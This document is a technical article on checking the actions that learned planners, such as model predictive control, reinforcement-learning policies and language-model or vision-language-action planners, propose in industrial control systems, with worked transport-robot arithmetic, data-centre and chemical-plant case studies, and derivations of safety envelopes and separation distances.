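# Verifying the Actions Chosen by Learned Planners in Industrial AI

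## How a learned decision component sits in an industrial control system

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, computers and drives that run physical equipment, such as a conveyor, a chemical reactor, a fleet of warehouse vehicles or a data centre's cooling. Engineers have traditionally written the rules these systems follow. They first used machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from data, mostly to interpret measurements, for example to find a defect in a camera image or predict when a generator would need repair. Learned components now also choose what the equipment does next, and a wrong choice can wreck machinery or injure someone. Verifying their actions means establishing, without relying on the learned component itself, that the actions satisfy the plant's safety constraints, which must hold whatever the task.

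An action is a single command to equipment, such as a speed, a valve position or "start conveyor". A plan is a sequence of actions that a component chooses before executing the first. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current observation or state to the next action. A planner is anything that proposes actions or plans, from a small network that outputs a speed to a large language model that writes a list of steps. A checker is a separate component that accepts, changes or rejects those proposals according to a specification, which consists of the safety constraints and the assumptions behind them.

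### From sensor to motor

For example, a transport robot might be driving at 1.6 m/s towards a stationary pallet that it has to collect, 1.0 m ahead. The robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at up to 2 m/s². It receives a new command every 0.2 s (its control period) and holds it until the next one arrives. Its learned policy now outputs a command of +1 m/s², the maximum acceleration. The safety constraint is that the robot must not run into the pallet, and the control system has to determine within a fraction of the control period whether the command may reach the motor.

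NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (computers that act on physical equipment). A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries it out. A learned system splits the controller's step into several stages.

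The first stage turns measurements into a state estimate, an approximate description of the system and its surroundings at that moment. For the robot, a laser range reading and a count of wheel turns might become "pallet at 1.0 m, speed 1.6 m/s". *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, strictly separates such estimates from confirmed outcomes, since a camera image can show an object's shape without revealing its mass or friction, and a closed gripper may be holding nothing. If the pallet is actually at 0.9 m, every stage that relies on the estimate inherits the error.

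The policy takes the estimate and produces its +1 m/s². D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the output of any such model "only a proposal", since an operator may have paused the line while the model was computing. If the proposal passes the checker, it goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads inputs and sets outputs in a fixed repeating scan. On a vehicle, it goes to a motor controller, which does much the same job. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for PLC programs written by language models, simulates this scan, with the program reading its inputs and committing its outputs before the plant responds. The motor then turns, the robot moves, and the sensors measure the result.

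Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, built the same chain for a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark in control research. An alarm starts the chain. Software summarizes the measurements as how far each variable is from its limit and how soon it will reach it. A language model reads the summary and returns one diagnosis and one proposed action. A separate validator checks the action against fixed ranges, rates of change and a limit on interventions. If the action changes the plant's settings, the validator also simulates the next six hours. An action that passes might give the ordinary feedback loops a new setpoint, the value that a loop tries to hold. Those loops move the valves, which the language model cannot command directly.

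*OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents run chemical processes during equipment faults, sets nearly the same limits. Its agent may change setpoints and the production target or start a standby pump, but the interface gives it no way to write to the plant's physical inputs, change a protection threshold or bypass the emergency shutdown. The transport robot's policy is much lower in the control system, directly above the motor controller, and has far less time to act.

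### Layers and time scales

Control loops nest, so that a slower loop can set the target for a faster one, and NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The usual map of the layers is ISA-95, a standard for connecting business software to plant control. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary* assigns sub-second responses to the automation layer, seconds to days to the layer that manages production, and days to months to business planning. D'Agati and colleagues add a band of their own for discrete commands such as restarting a conveyor. It runs from milliseconds to seconds, between the interlocks in certified PLC programs, which act in under 50 ms, and planning on a scale of minutes. (An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or stops equipment under stated conditions.)

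| Layer | What it does | Typical time scale | For the transport robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business planning | Decides what to make, buy and ship | Days to months | Customer order |
| Manufacturing execution | Schedules and dispatches work | Seconds to days, often minutes | "Fetch this pallet" |
| Learned planner and checker | Proposes and screens actions | Milliseconds to seconds | +1 m/s², renewed every 0.2 s |
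| PLC or motor controller | Runs the feedback loops | Under a second | Current to the motor |
| Interlocks and safety-rated layer | Stops the equipment | Tens of milliseconds | Emergency braking |

These figures are only typical, because the required speed depends on the process. In one decision that Alhazmi documents, the alarm came 2.9 hours into the run and the action took effect about three minutes later. This was soon enough because the reactor's pressure was rising slowly. D'Agati and colleagues assume about a second of computing time for a language-model planner in an assembly station. At a steady 1.6 m/s, the robot has already reached the pallet by the end of that second.

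The manufacturing execution system (MES) turns orders into work on the shop floor. It dispatches jobs, tracks materials and confirms that workers are qualified for their assigned tasks. In a warehouse, a warehouse management system manages the stock. The MES supplies a learned planner with tasks, but it can also introduce unexpected changes. In an example from D'Agati and colleagues, the MES switches a station to another product variant while a command to restart the conveyor is still waiting for an operator's confirmation, so the command is well formed but out of date when it arrives.

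The safety-rated layer is at the bottom. It consists of hardware and software certified to stop or limit a machine independently of the ordinary control system. In a chemical plant, this is the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when it crosses preset thresholds. Designers often separate it completely from ordinary control so that a failure there cannot disable it, although some newer products let the two exchange data. A mobile robot has a smaller equivalent, typically a certified scanner that cuts the drive when an object enters a protected zone.

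The safety-rated layer should not do all the checking, because it checks only a few thresholds and acts when the plant is already in trouble. Stopping the plant is also expensive and can cause harm. Alhazmi points out that a chemical plant that trips (shuts itself down automatically) loses production and then has to go through the shutdown and start-up phases, where process accidents concentrate.

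Government advice keeps learned components out of this layer. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It places predictive models in the operational layers and language models mostly in the business layers, and it advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Yet in 2026 research, Alhazmi's language model chose corrective actions with no human in the loop, though in simulation.

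### Why nobody can read a policy line by line

An engineer can review a PLC program. If the conveyor may start only when the guard is closed, some line of the program enforces that rule, and a reviewer can find the line and trace it back to the written requirement. Safety engineering relies on being able to do this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the standard process, the V-model, which starts from requirements and a specification and works through design and testing to acceptance and maintenance. It aims to catch errors while they are still cheap to fix.

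Training a neural network adjusts its numerical parameters, millions or billions of them in a large model, to reduce the error on a set of examples. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement. The National Academies' committee concludes that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large network for gaps or errors. They also cannot trust the network on inputs unlike its training data, and such inputs are difficult to recognise with existing methods. CISA considers it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be good enough for industrial use.

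The committee also compares error rates. A 5 per cent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, whereas the practices for safety-critical software aim at failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures wrong labels per image and the second measures failures of a subsystem, but the gap of more than seven orders of magnitude is large enough that the comparison is still useful.

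Engineers cannot gain confidence in a learned policy by reading it, but they have three other ways to do so. Testing runs the component on chosen cases, such as ten thousand simulated approaches to a pallet, and records what happens. Verification, in the strict sense, proves a statement for every case the specification covers, including distances and speeds that nobody tried. (Engineers also use the word more loosely for the whole programme of reviews and tests in the V-model.) Runtime checking examines each output as it appears during operation, without explaining the policy. A runtime checker may only raise an alarm, or it may be able to block or alter the command, which the literature calls runtime enforcement.

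### What a claim of safety covers

Safety and success need separate measurements because a planner can do well on one and badly on the other. A robot that brakes to a halt and stays there is safe, but it has failed to collect the pallet. Alhazmi's benchmark has 39 episodes, made up of 13 scenarios each run with three different patterns of measurement noise. The plant's ordinary controls stayed within all hard limits in 24 episodes and tripped in the other 15. In nine of the 24 safe episodes, the controls failed at the task because they could not follow a change in the product's grade.

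Alhazmi's main measure counts both an orderly shutdown and a trip as failures, although an orderly shutdown may be the safe choice. On this measure, the best-known configuration of the language model scored 39 out of 39. A scripted rule table, given the same summary and validator, also kept the plant within its limits in the 15 episodes that had tripped the ordinary controls. The perfect score therefore does little to show how much of the safety came from the model's reasoning rather than from the system around it.

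*PLCWorld* defines completion requirements and safety constraints as conditions on the plant's states and events, and it checks a claim of completion against the state of the simulated plant after the outputs have taken effect. This is the right check because a program can report that a part is in position when the part has jammed halfway.

The word "safe" has a further ambiguity. A checker tests only whether a constraint holds, but the National Academies' committee stresses that safety engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. They consider a system safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, is below the level society will tolerate. Showing that a constraint always holds supports that judgement but isn't enough to establish it, because the constraint may be wrong or another may be missing.

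Every proof, and every checker that looks ahead, relies on a mathematical model of the equipment, and the real equipment can behave differently. For example, a proof that a robot can stop in time might assume braking at 2 m/s². If the floor is wet and the wheels deliver less braking, the robot may hit a pallet even though the proof is still valid.

For example, in one of Alhazmi's runs, a disturbance had altered the composition of the reactants while the plant was running at raised output. The language model, set to use little reasoning, misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve, switched on the wrong protective component and made a series of setpoint corrections. The validator approved every action, but the liquid level in one vessel rose until the interlock tripped the plant. The validator had checked the actions against a simulation of the plant in its nominal condition, without the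 disturbance. It was also built only to veto actions that would cause a trip, not to ensure that action was taken to prevent one. With more reasoning, the same model in the same scenario found the right cause and kept the plant running. Alhazmi claims no general effect from this single pair of runs. The plant was also simulated, and real equipment departs from its model in ways that simulator designers have not anticipated.

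### Four points at which to check an action

The earliest opportunity to check the policy comes before deployment, when engineers can test it or try to prove something about its behaviour over a whole range of states without a real-time deadline. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic non-production systems with real hardware in the loop before going near production. For the robot, engineers would check whether the policy ever produces a dangerous command at any distance and speed it may meet. The result holds only while the policy and the plant remain unchanged.

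When a planner commits to several steps at once, a checker can examine the whole plan before it runs. A robot forklift, for example, might plan to approach, lower its forks, lift and reverse. The checker can catch a step that is harmless alone but dangerous after the previous one. *From Detection to Action* (2026) uses language-model agents to recover process plants from faults. It validates each recovery plan against the interlocks, the permitted operating ranges and the process dynamics, and resorts to a safety fallback if no plan is admissible. Checking a plan in advance depends on predicting the state of the plant when the later steps run.

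A checker that runs at each command has fresher information but less time. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent on a test plant of commercial air-handling equipment, of the kind used in industrial dry rooms. One fixed piece of code checks every command. It confirms that the agent may write to that variable, that the value is in the permitted range, and that no person has adjusted the plant recently. It also enforces limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and the wait between changes. These rules are sensible for a slow plant, but they would not be enough for the robot. Its command of +1 m/s² is within the permitted range, and a check must also use the distance and the speed to determine whether the command is safe at that moment.

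The last point at which a command can be checked is the actuator, where PLC interlocks and the safety-rated layer act directly on the equipment. A check here can use the controller's own current inputs instead of a copy sent over a network, and it applies to every command, regardless of its source. However, its responses are mostly very simple. For example, the robot's protective scanner can cut the drive but cannot work out a better approach to the pallet.

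An action that passes one of these points may still fail the next, so a system needs to record which ones it has passed. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes separate states for an evaluated plan, an admitted action and an observed effect. It also separates "hold", for when the checker lacks a fact it needs, from "reject", for when reliable facts confirm a violation. A software job can wait during a hold, but the robot, moving at 1.6 m/s, travels another 0.32 m in every control period, so a checker that withholds the +1 m/s² command has to send the motor a different one.

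## How learned planners turn perception into actions

Several kinds of planner could have produced the robot's +1 m/s² command. Some predict where the robot will be a second later and make that prediction available to a checker, while others output only the command. Industrial systems and the research behind them mostly use four designs.

| Design | What enters | What it computes | What leaves | What a checker can inspect |
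|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model with an optimiser | State estimate, targets, limits | The cheapest predicted command sequence within the limits | The first command of that sequence | Predicted states, limits, command |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | Measured process variables | A trained function from measurements to commands | Setpoints or valve positions | The command, and predictions if the design keeps them |
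| Language model with fixed skills | Instruction, scene description or images, list of skills | Text that names the next steps | A list of skills with arguments | Each step, its arguments, the order |
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images, written instruction | A direct mapping from images and text to motion | A short block of motion commands | The motion alone |

In every design, the checker can add its own sensors and its own model of the plant.

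### A learned model inside an optimiser

The usual optimiser in the first design is model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in control engineering. At every control period, MPC uses the latest state estimate to predict the results of possible command sequences, then picks the sequence that minimises its objective function while staying within the limits. It sends only the first command to the equipment and then repeats the calculation with new measurements, which reduces the damage from modelling errors and unexpected disturbances.

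Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, write the problem for a vehicle as follows:

minimise J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + J_N(x_N)

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), x_min ≤ xᵢ ≤ x_max, u_min ≤ uᵢ ≤ u_max, and xᵢ in Ω_free

Here xᵢ is the state at step i, uᵢ is the command, J is the cost, f is the model of how the vehicle responds, and Ω_free is the set of collision-free states. N is the horizon, the number of steps the optimiser looks ahead.

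For the transport robot, x consists of the distance to the pallet and the speed v, and u is the acceleration. In one period of 0.2 s, the robot covers 0.2v + 0.02u metres and its speed changes by 0.2u. With a horizon of three periods, the optimiser can choose +1 m/s² followed by two periods of full braking, because the predicted distance at the end is still 0.10 m. But the robot would still be moving at 1.0 m/s and would need 0.25 m to stop. With a horizon of four periods, the robot's predicted final position is 0.06 m inside the pallet even with full braking after the first period, so no sequence that starts with +1 m/s² satisfies the constraint and the optimiser has to choose a lower acceleration. Designers avoid this problem by using a longer horizon or requiring every plan to end at a standstill.

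Machine learning can supply several parts of this problem. A neural network may locate the pallet, predict where a passing forklift will go, or provide the model f. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how MPC turns predicted obstacles into constraints. Representing obstacles as boxes gives simple linear inequalities but requires a lot of computation in a crowd. Smooth shapes such as ellipsoids need fewer constraints but may keep the robot further away than necessary. The optimiser uses all these inputs as if they were correct, so an error in the pallet's position puts the constraint in the wrong place.

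A trial by Google engineers shows that this design may need little learning. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues controlled the fans and water valves of dozens of air-handling units on a server floor. They began with a model that predicted no change, then varied the controls at random for about three hours, staying within a safe range and limiting the size of each step. They fitted a linear model of temperatures and air pressures to these data. The optimiser solved for roughly 1,200 variables every 30 seconds.

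The controller built on three hours of deliberate variation had running costs about 7 per cent below those of one built on a week of historical records. The old controllers had held conditions so steady that their records contained little information about what the fans and valves could do. Compared with those old controllers, the new one cut average cost by about 6 per cent when it pursued the same temperature target, and by about 9 per cent when it directly regulated the air in front of the servers. These figures come from comparing single days of operation with one week, and Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that precise savings would take longer to establish.

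Using MPC doesn't by itself make a safety limit a constraint. Their controller put hard constraints on the ranges and step sizes of the fans and valves, but it only penalised temperatures and pressures in the objective, by their squared distance from a target. The optimiser could therefore choose a warmer aisle if that saved enough fan power and water. A checker could still have caught this before the command was sent, because the predicted temperatures were available.

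### A policy trained by reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) moves most of the calculation from operation to training. The learner tries actions, in a simulator or on the real plant, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected return:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

In this sum, r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Once trained, a policy network needs only one quick evaluation per command. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports costs 8 per cent below the baseline, a saving comparable to those that other work attributes to MPC, with a fraction of MPC's computation during operation.

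If the network maps measurements straight to valve positions, a checker sees only the valve positions. Some reinforcement learning systems give a checker more to inspect. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a system called BCOOLER on the chillers of two commercial sites. It took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, and its reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. They trained a group of networks to predict the consequences of any candidate settings, instead of training a network to output the settings directly.

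Every five minutes, BCOOLER samples about 100,000 candidate settings that respect the fixed limits on actions. For each candidate, the networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement will reach. BCOOLER discards the candidate if a predicted measurement, plus a margin that grows with the differences between the networks' predictions, breaks a limit. It usually selects the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tries another to gather data. The building's control system then applies further safety checks and may change the command.

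Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions and 24 on future measurements. They could guarantee the limits on actions, although these sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action. The limits on future measurements held only if the predictions were correct.

### Why a penalty does not enforce a limit

Subtracting reward for unsafe behaviour does not guarantee a safe policy, because the return is a sum and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

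Suppose the transport robot loses one point for every second a job takes and P points for hitting the pallet. A cautious approach never collides. A fast one saves half a second but collides with probability p, so it has the better average score whenever p × P is below 0.5. With a penalty of 100 points, training favours the fast approach as long as it collides in fewer than one run in 200. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to one run in 2,000, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. If every approach carries some risk, a large enough penalty means the robot scores best by never approaching the pallet.

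Even a well-chosen collision penalty affects the policy only during training. The trained network maps the state to a command without calculating a score. In a state unlike its training data, it may output +1 m/s² even if that would cause a collision, however large the penalty was. By contrast, a hard constraint in an optimiser excludes any action sequence predicted to cause a collision, however much time that sequence would save, provided that the model is right and some permitted sequence exists.

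Luo and colleagues knew that small, occasional violations of the temperature limits were acceptable, but found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. This was one reason they discarded candidates instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that corrected actions after the policy had chosen them, which makes the correction a kind of safety filter. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on the reward. It had also learned from existing behaviour before its RL training, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

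### Two deployments and what they measured

From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. This saved around 40 per cent in the cooling systems involved, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), but operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, though useful. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sent the selected settings from the cloud to the site.

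The vetting had two layers. Software in the cloud removed actions in which the model had low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the incoming settings against its own limits. If the learned controller violated a constraint, the plant switched smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time. Google confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some energy savings.

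Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency improved by 12 per cent at launch and by around 30 per cent nine months later. These are company figures measured against the sites' past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of the gain. The evidence for the earlier 40 per cent figure is weaker still. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the figure has been criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

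There is some doubt about whether the system counts as RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) omits it for lack of a public primary source showing that the controller uses RL rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google, describe the core of BCOOLER as similar to the data-centre algorithm, which makes the RL label plausible. The label matters little for checking, because in both systems a network predicts the results of candidate actions, and a checker can compare those predictions with the limits.

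The BCOOLER trials are better evidence of savings, because the learned system and the existing controller alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and load. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a mixed-use building than the existing rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned for the trial. The paper breaks down compliance with temperature and flow limits for one site, where BCOOLER kept to them about as often as the existing controller did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the chillers ran near capacity and there was less to optimise. The trial design is sound, but the developers ran the trials with the company that supplied the existing controllers, so the savings weren't measured independently.

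Most newer claims about data centres come from vendors. Phaidra (2026), which sells an RL agent for liquid-cooled servers, claims that the agent's temperature overshoots are 75 to 80 per cent smaller than those of a well-tuned conventional controller. The agent responds to the servers' power draw, which rises minutes before the coolant warms up.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has the longest-running example in the chemical industry. Its RL algorithm controls a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, and operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this. The policy sets the valve positions directly, so it works at a much lower level of the control system than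 Google's does.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account from a Yokogawa-sponsored conference, describes how the plant introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm in stages. The algorithm first learned on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour and trained it further if they could not explain what it did. Operators then spent six months reading its recommendations and typing the acceptable ones into the plant's control system. After that, the algorithm controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

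The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls several calls from operators during this run asking whether they could stop the system, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. After a maintenance shutdown, the system ran for a year, through swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. By 2026, ENEOS reported more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model.

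Four years in production is impressive, but all the evidence comes from the vendor and its customer. The companies chose a column where ordinary control worked poorly and compared RL with manual operation, so the steam figure doesn't show that RL would beat a good MPC controller. Their accounts also differ on robustness. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant's modifications, but according to Yokogawa's later customer story, a new, more stable version started up after the shutdown. This difference matters to anyone relying on earlier checks of the policy.

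### Language models that choose among fixed skills

A third kind of planner uses a language model to choose among skills that engineers have already programmed or trained, such as driving to a location or lifting a load. The chosen skill then controls the motion. The model receives an instruction, the list of skills, a description of the scene and, in some cases, camera images. Gao and colleagues cite PaLM-E, a robot model that converts images and sensor values into the same kind of input as words, so one network processes both the request and the scene.

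For the transport robot, the output might be "drive to pallet 7, lower forks, drive forward 1.2 m, lift, reverse". A checker can read this plan before the robot moves and check whether pallet 7 exists, whether 1.2 m is an allowed distance and whether the forks are lowered before the robot drives under the load. Alhazmi's chemical-plant agent is a one-step version of the same design, in which the validator examines a single named action.

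The skill that drives to the pallet generates the +1 m/s² command after the plan is made, so a check of the plan can confirm a sensible order of steps but miss a dangerous speed. The skills therefore need their own checks. The plan also stays well formed if the forks fail to engage, so only a new measurement can reveal that failure.

### Models that output motion directly

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motion commands, without choosing from a list of skills. It usually outputs the commands in short blocks so that the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next block. Gao and colleagues point out that the designer then has to decide when commands based on a new observation should replace the rest of an old block.

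With five commands in a block, the transport robot would be committed to a full second of motion. If the block were five zeros, meaning "keep the present speed", the robot could still stop in time after the first command, with 0.04 m to spare, but carrying out all five would bring it to the pallet in the fourth period. A checker therefore has to simulate the entire block or check each command as its turn comes. It must also determine the pallet's position independently, because the block contains no estimate of that position and no reason for the motion.

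In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model of this type. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports a 96 per cent success rate at packing car parts in a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz. Across the company's evaluations, success ranged from 30 to 100 per cent depending on the task. The Mercedes-Benz figure comes from the developer and measures how often the robot completed the work. It doesn't measure safety, because a part left in the wrong slot and a robot arm striking a worker would both count as failures. At that rate, a station attempting 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on about 40, and a person might have to reach into the robot's workspace to fix them.

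The safety work the company announced with the release consists of better physical steerability and a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get around a model's restrictions. Both concern the model's own behaviour, so the robot or the factory would still have to provide a separate check on the model's commands.

Direct-motion models can be small. Hitachi (2026) has developed one for jobs such as wire-harness assembly that has hundreds of thousands of parameters, compared with billions in large language models. It combines vision with force sensing and issues up to 100 commands a second, while Hitachi puts earlier robot AI at about ten. At that top rate, a checker has only 10 milliseconds per command. Hitachi also advertises that the model can keep learning on site from successful attempts, which may well improve its work, but each update puts the earlier tests out of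 date.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

Learned planners differ in how many intermediate results people can read between the sensor input and the motor command. A modular system has separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control, which pass data to each other in defined formats. An end-to-end system uses a single network trained to turn sensor data into commands.

The main argument for modular systems is that engineers can examine the intermediate results, and BCOOLER is a good example. Its early networks, trained on records from the old controller, predicted energy use accurately but relied very little on the settings they were meant to evaluate. The old controller had rarely changed those settings, so the networks could predict well without them. The usual error score did not reveal the fault. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one input at a time, such as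 moving the chilled-water setpoint up or down by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with the change physics implied. They then gave each group of predictions its own selected inputs and its own part of the network, which brought the results closer to expectations. Engineers could not run this test on a policy that outputs only settings, because it makes no energy prediction.

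Separate components also make failures easier to trace. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the motion late, and records from the individual components can distinguish these causes. Hu and colleagues find that developers of road vehicles often restrict learning to higher-level choices, such as when to change lanes, and keep conventional methods at the lower levels as a safeguard.

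The case for end-to-end systems is that every hand-written interface discards information. A perception module might report a pallet as a rectangle with a position and a width. If a board is broken, the rectangle omits the damage visible in the camera image, so the planner can't respond to it. The problem is worse for soft objects. Engineers can describe a pallet with a few numbers, but not a cable that bends as the robot handles it. This difficulty helps explain why Hitachi chose wire harnesses to demonstrate its model.

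Data centres provide some measured support for a weaker version of this argument. The old controllers on Google's server floor each managed one air-handling unit from nearby readings, and some units ran at full capacity while others did little. Lazic and colleagues got their savings partly by choosing all the settings together. BCOOLER also learned to compensate for some sensors that were out of calibration, an error that a fixed interface would have passed on. Because both systems kept explicit predictions and limits, they show that dividing a decision too finely can make control worse, but not that a single opaque network is the remedy.

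None of these results compares a modular and an end-to-end planner on the same industrial task, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Shen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for mobile robots. They describe direct policies as fast and compact but weak on generalisation and safety guarantees. They consider combinations of learned and classical planners easier to interpret but sensitive to the quality of the learned part.

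An end-to-end planner saves less engineering work than it seems to if its actions must be checked. A checker that must prevent a transport robot from hitting a pallet needs numerical values for the robot's speed and its distance from the pallet. If the planner has no interface that provides these values, engineers have to build one for the checker.

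## Writing safety requirements as conditions a machine can check

Given the robot's speed and its distance from the pallet, a checker still needs a rule for which combinations are acceptable. "Do not run into the pallet" is clear to a person, but a program cannot evaluate it until someone has defined the forbidden state, chosen measurements that detect it and worked out how early the robot has to react.

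### From a hazard to a limit

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the equipment could cause harm and estimates how severe and how likely each one is. For the transport robot, one entry is a collision with a pallet. The unsafe state is contact with the pallet while the robot is still moving towards it. Two measurable variables, the robot's distance d from the pallet and its speed v, describe how close it is to that state.

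The limit comes from the braking distance. A robot that brakes at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. It can stop before the pallet if

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 1.6 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 1.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.64 m to stop. The pallet is 1.0 m away, so the condition holds with 0.36 m to spare.

Those 0.36 m have to absorb every error in the numbers. If a wet floor reduced the braking to 1.28 m/s², the robot would need the full metre. Designers therefore add a margin by using the weakest braking they are prepared to guarantee, b_min, and subtracting the largest expected error in the distance, e:

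d − e ≥ v²/(2b_min)

With e = 0.1 m and b_min = 1.6 m/s², the left side is 0.9 m and the right side is 0.8 m, so the robot still passes. With b_min = 1.4 m/s² it fails and has to slow down earlier, even on a dry floor where it could have stopped easily. A larger margin makes every approach take longer.

### Why the constraint has to describe recoverable states

The constraint d > 0, meaning that the robot is not touching the pallet now, would be simpler but too weak, because it becomes false only once the robot has hit the pallet. A robot 0.5 m from the pallet and approaching at 1.6 m/s satisfies it, but no available command can prevent the collision, because braking takes 0.64 m.

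The constraint has to describe recoverable states, from which some available action sequence keeps the safety constraints satisfied from then on. The braking condition does this for a robot that drives in a straight line towards a stationary object. (If the robot could also steer around the pallet, some states that fail the condition would still be recoverable, and the condition would be stricter than necessary.)

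Full braking also preserves the condition, because the distance to the pallet and the braking distance shrink by the same amount until the robot stops. After 0.2 s of braking from the example state, the robot is 0.72 m from the pallet and moving at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.36 m to stop, so it still has 0.36 m to spare.

Rueß and Burton (2022) state this property in general form in *Safe AI*, a white paper on safety engineering for learned systems. They define the safety envelope, S, as the set of states known to be safe, which excludes any state whose safety is unknown. They require that EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that emergency braking from any state in the envelope must lead to a state that is also in the envelope.

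Rueß and Burton also work backwards from the envelope to requirements on individual components, such as what the perception system must deliver for the controller to keep the system inside S. For the robot, a rule about collisions becomes a rule that the scanner may overstate the distance to the pallet by at most e. The method is easy to apply to one robot and one pallet, but they concede that engineers still know very little about constructing safety envelopes systematically for more complicated surroundings.

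### Keeping a distance from people

A pallet stays put, whereas a person can walk towards the robot while it brakes. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, accounts for both movements in its protective separation distance, the smallest permissible gap between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula:

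S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table applies the formula to the transport robot at 1.6 m/s, with a person in place of the pallet. The assumed reaction time is one control period, 0.2 s, and the robot brakes as before, in 0.8 s. ISO wrote the formula for industrial robots, typically arms, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.60 m |
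| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts braking | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.64 m |
| C | How far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before detection | 0.10 m (assumed) |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m (assumed) |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.05 m (assumed) |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 2.81 m |

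The person's speed is set to 1.6 m/s, the default walking speed for systems that do not measure it. More than half of the total distance comes from the person's movement, so one metre, which was enough for a pallet, is far too little here.

A checker can also use the formula in the other direction. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the requirement that the actual gap S never falls below S_p translates into a maximum speed towards the person:

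v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − U)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T is the reaction time and U is the sum of the last three terms in the table. With a person 1.0 m away, the transport robot may drive at no more than 0.39 m/s, and at 0.57 m it must stand still.

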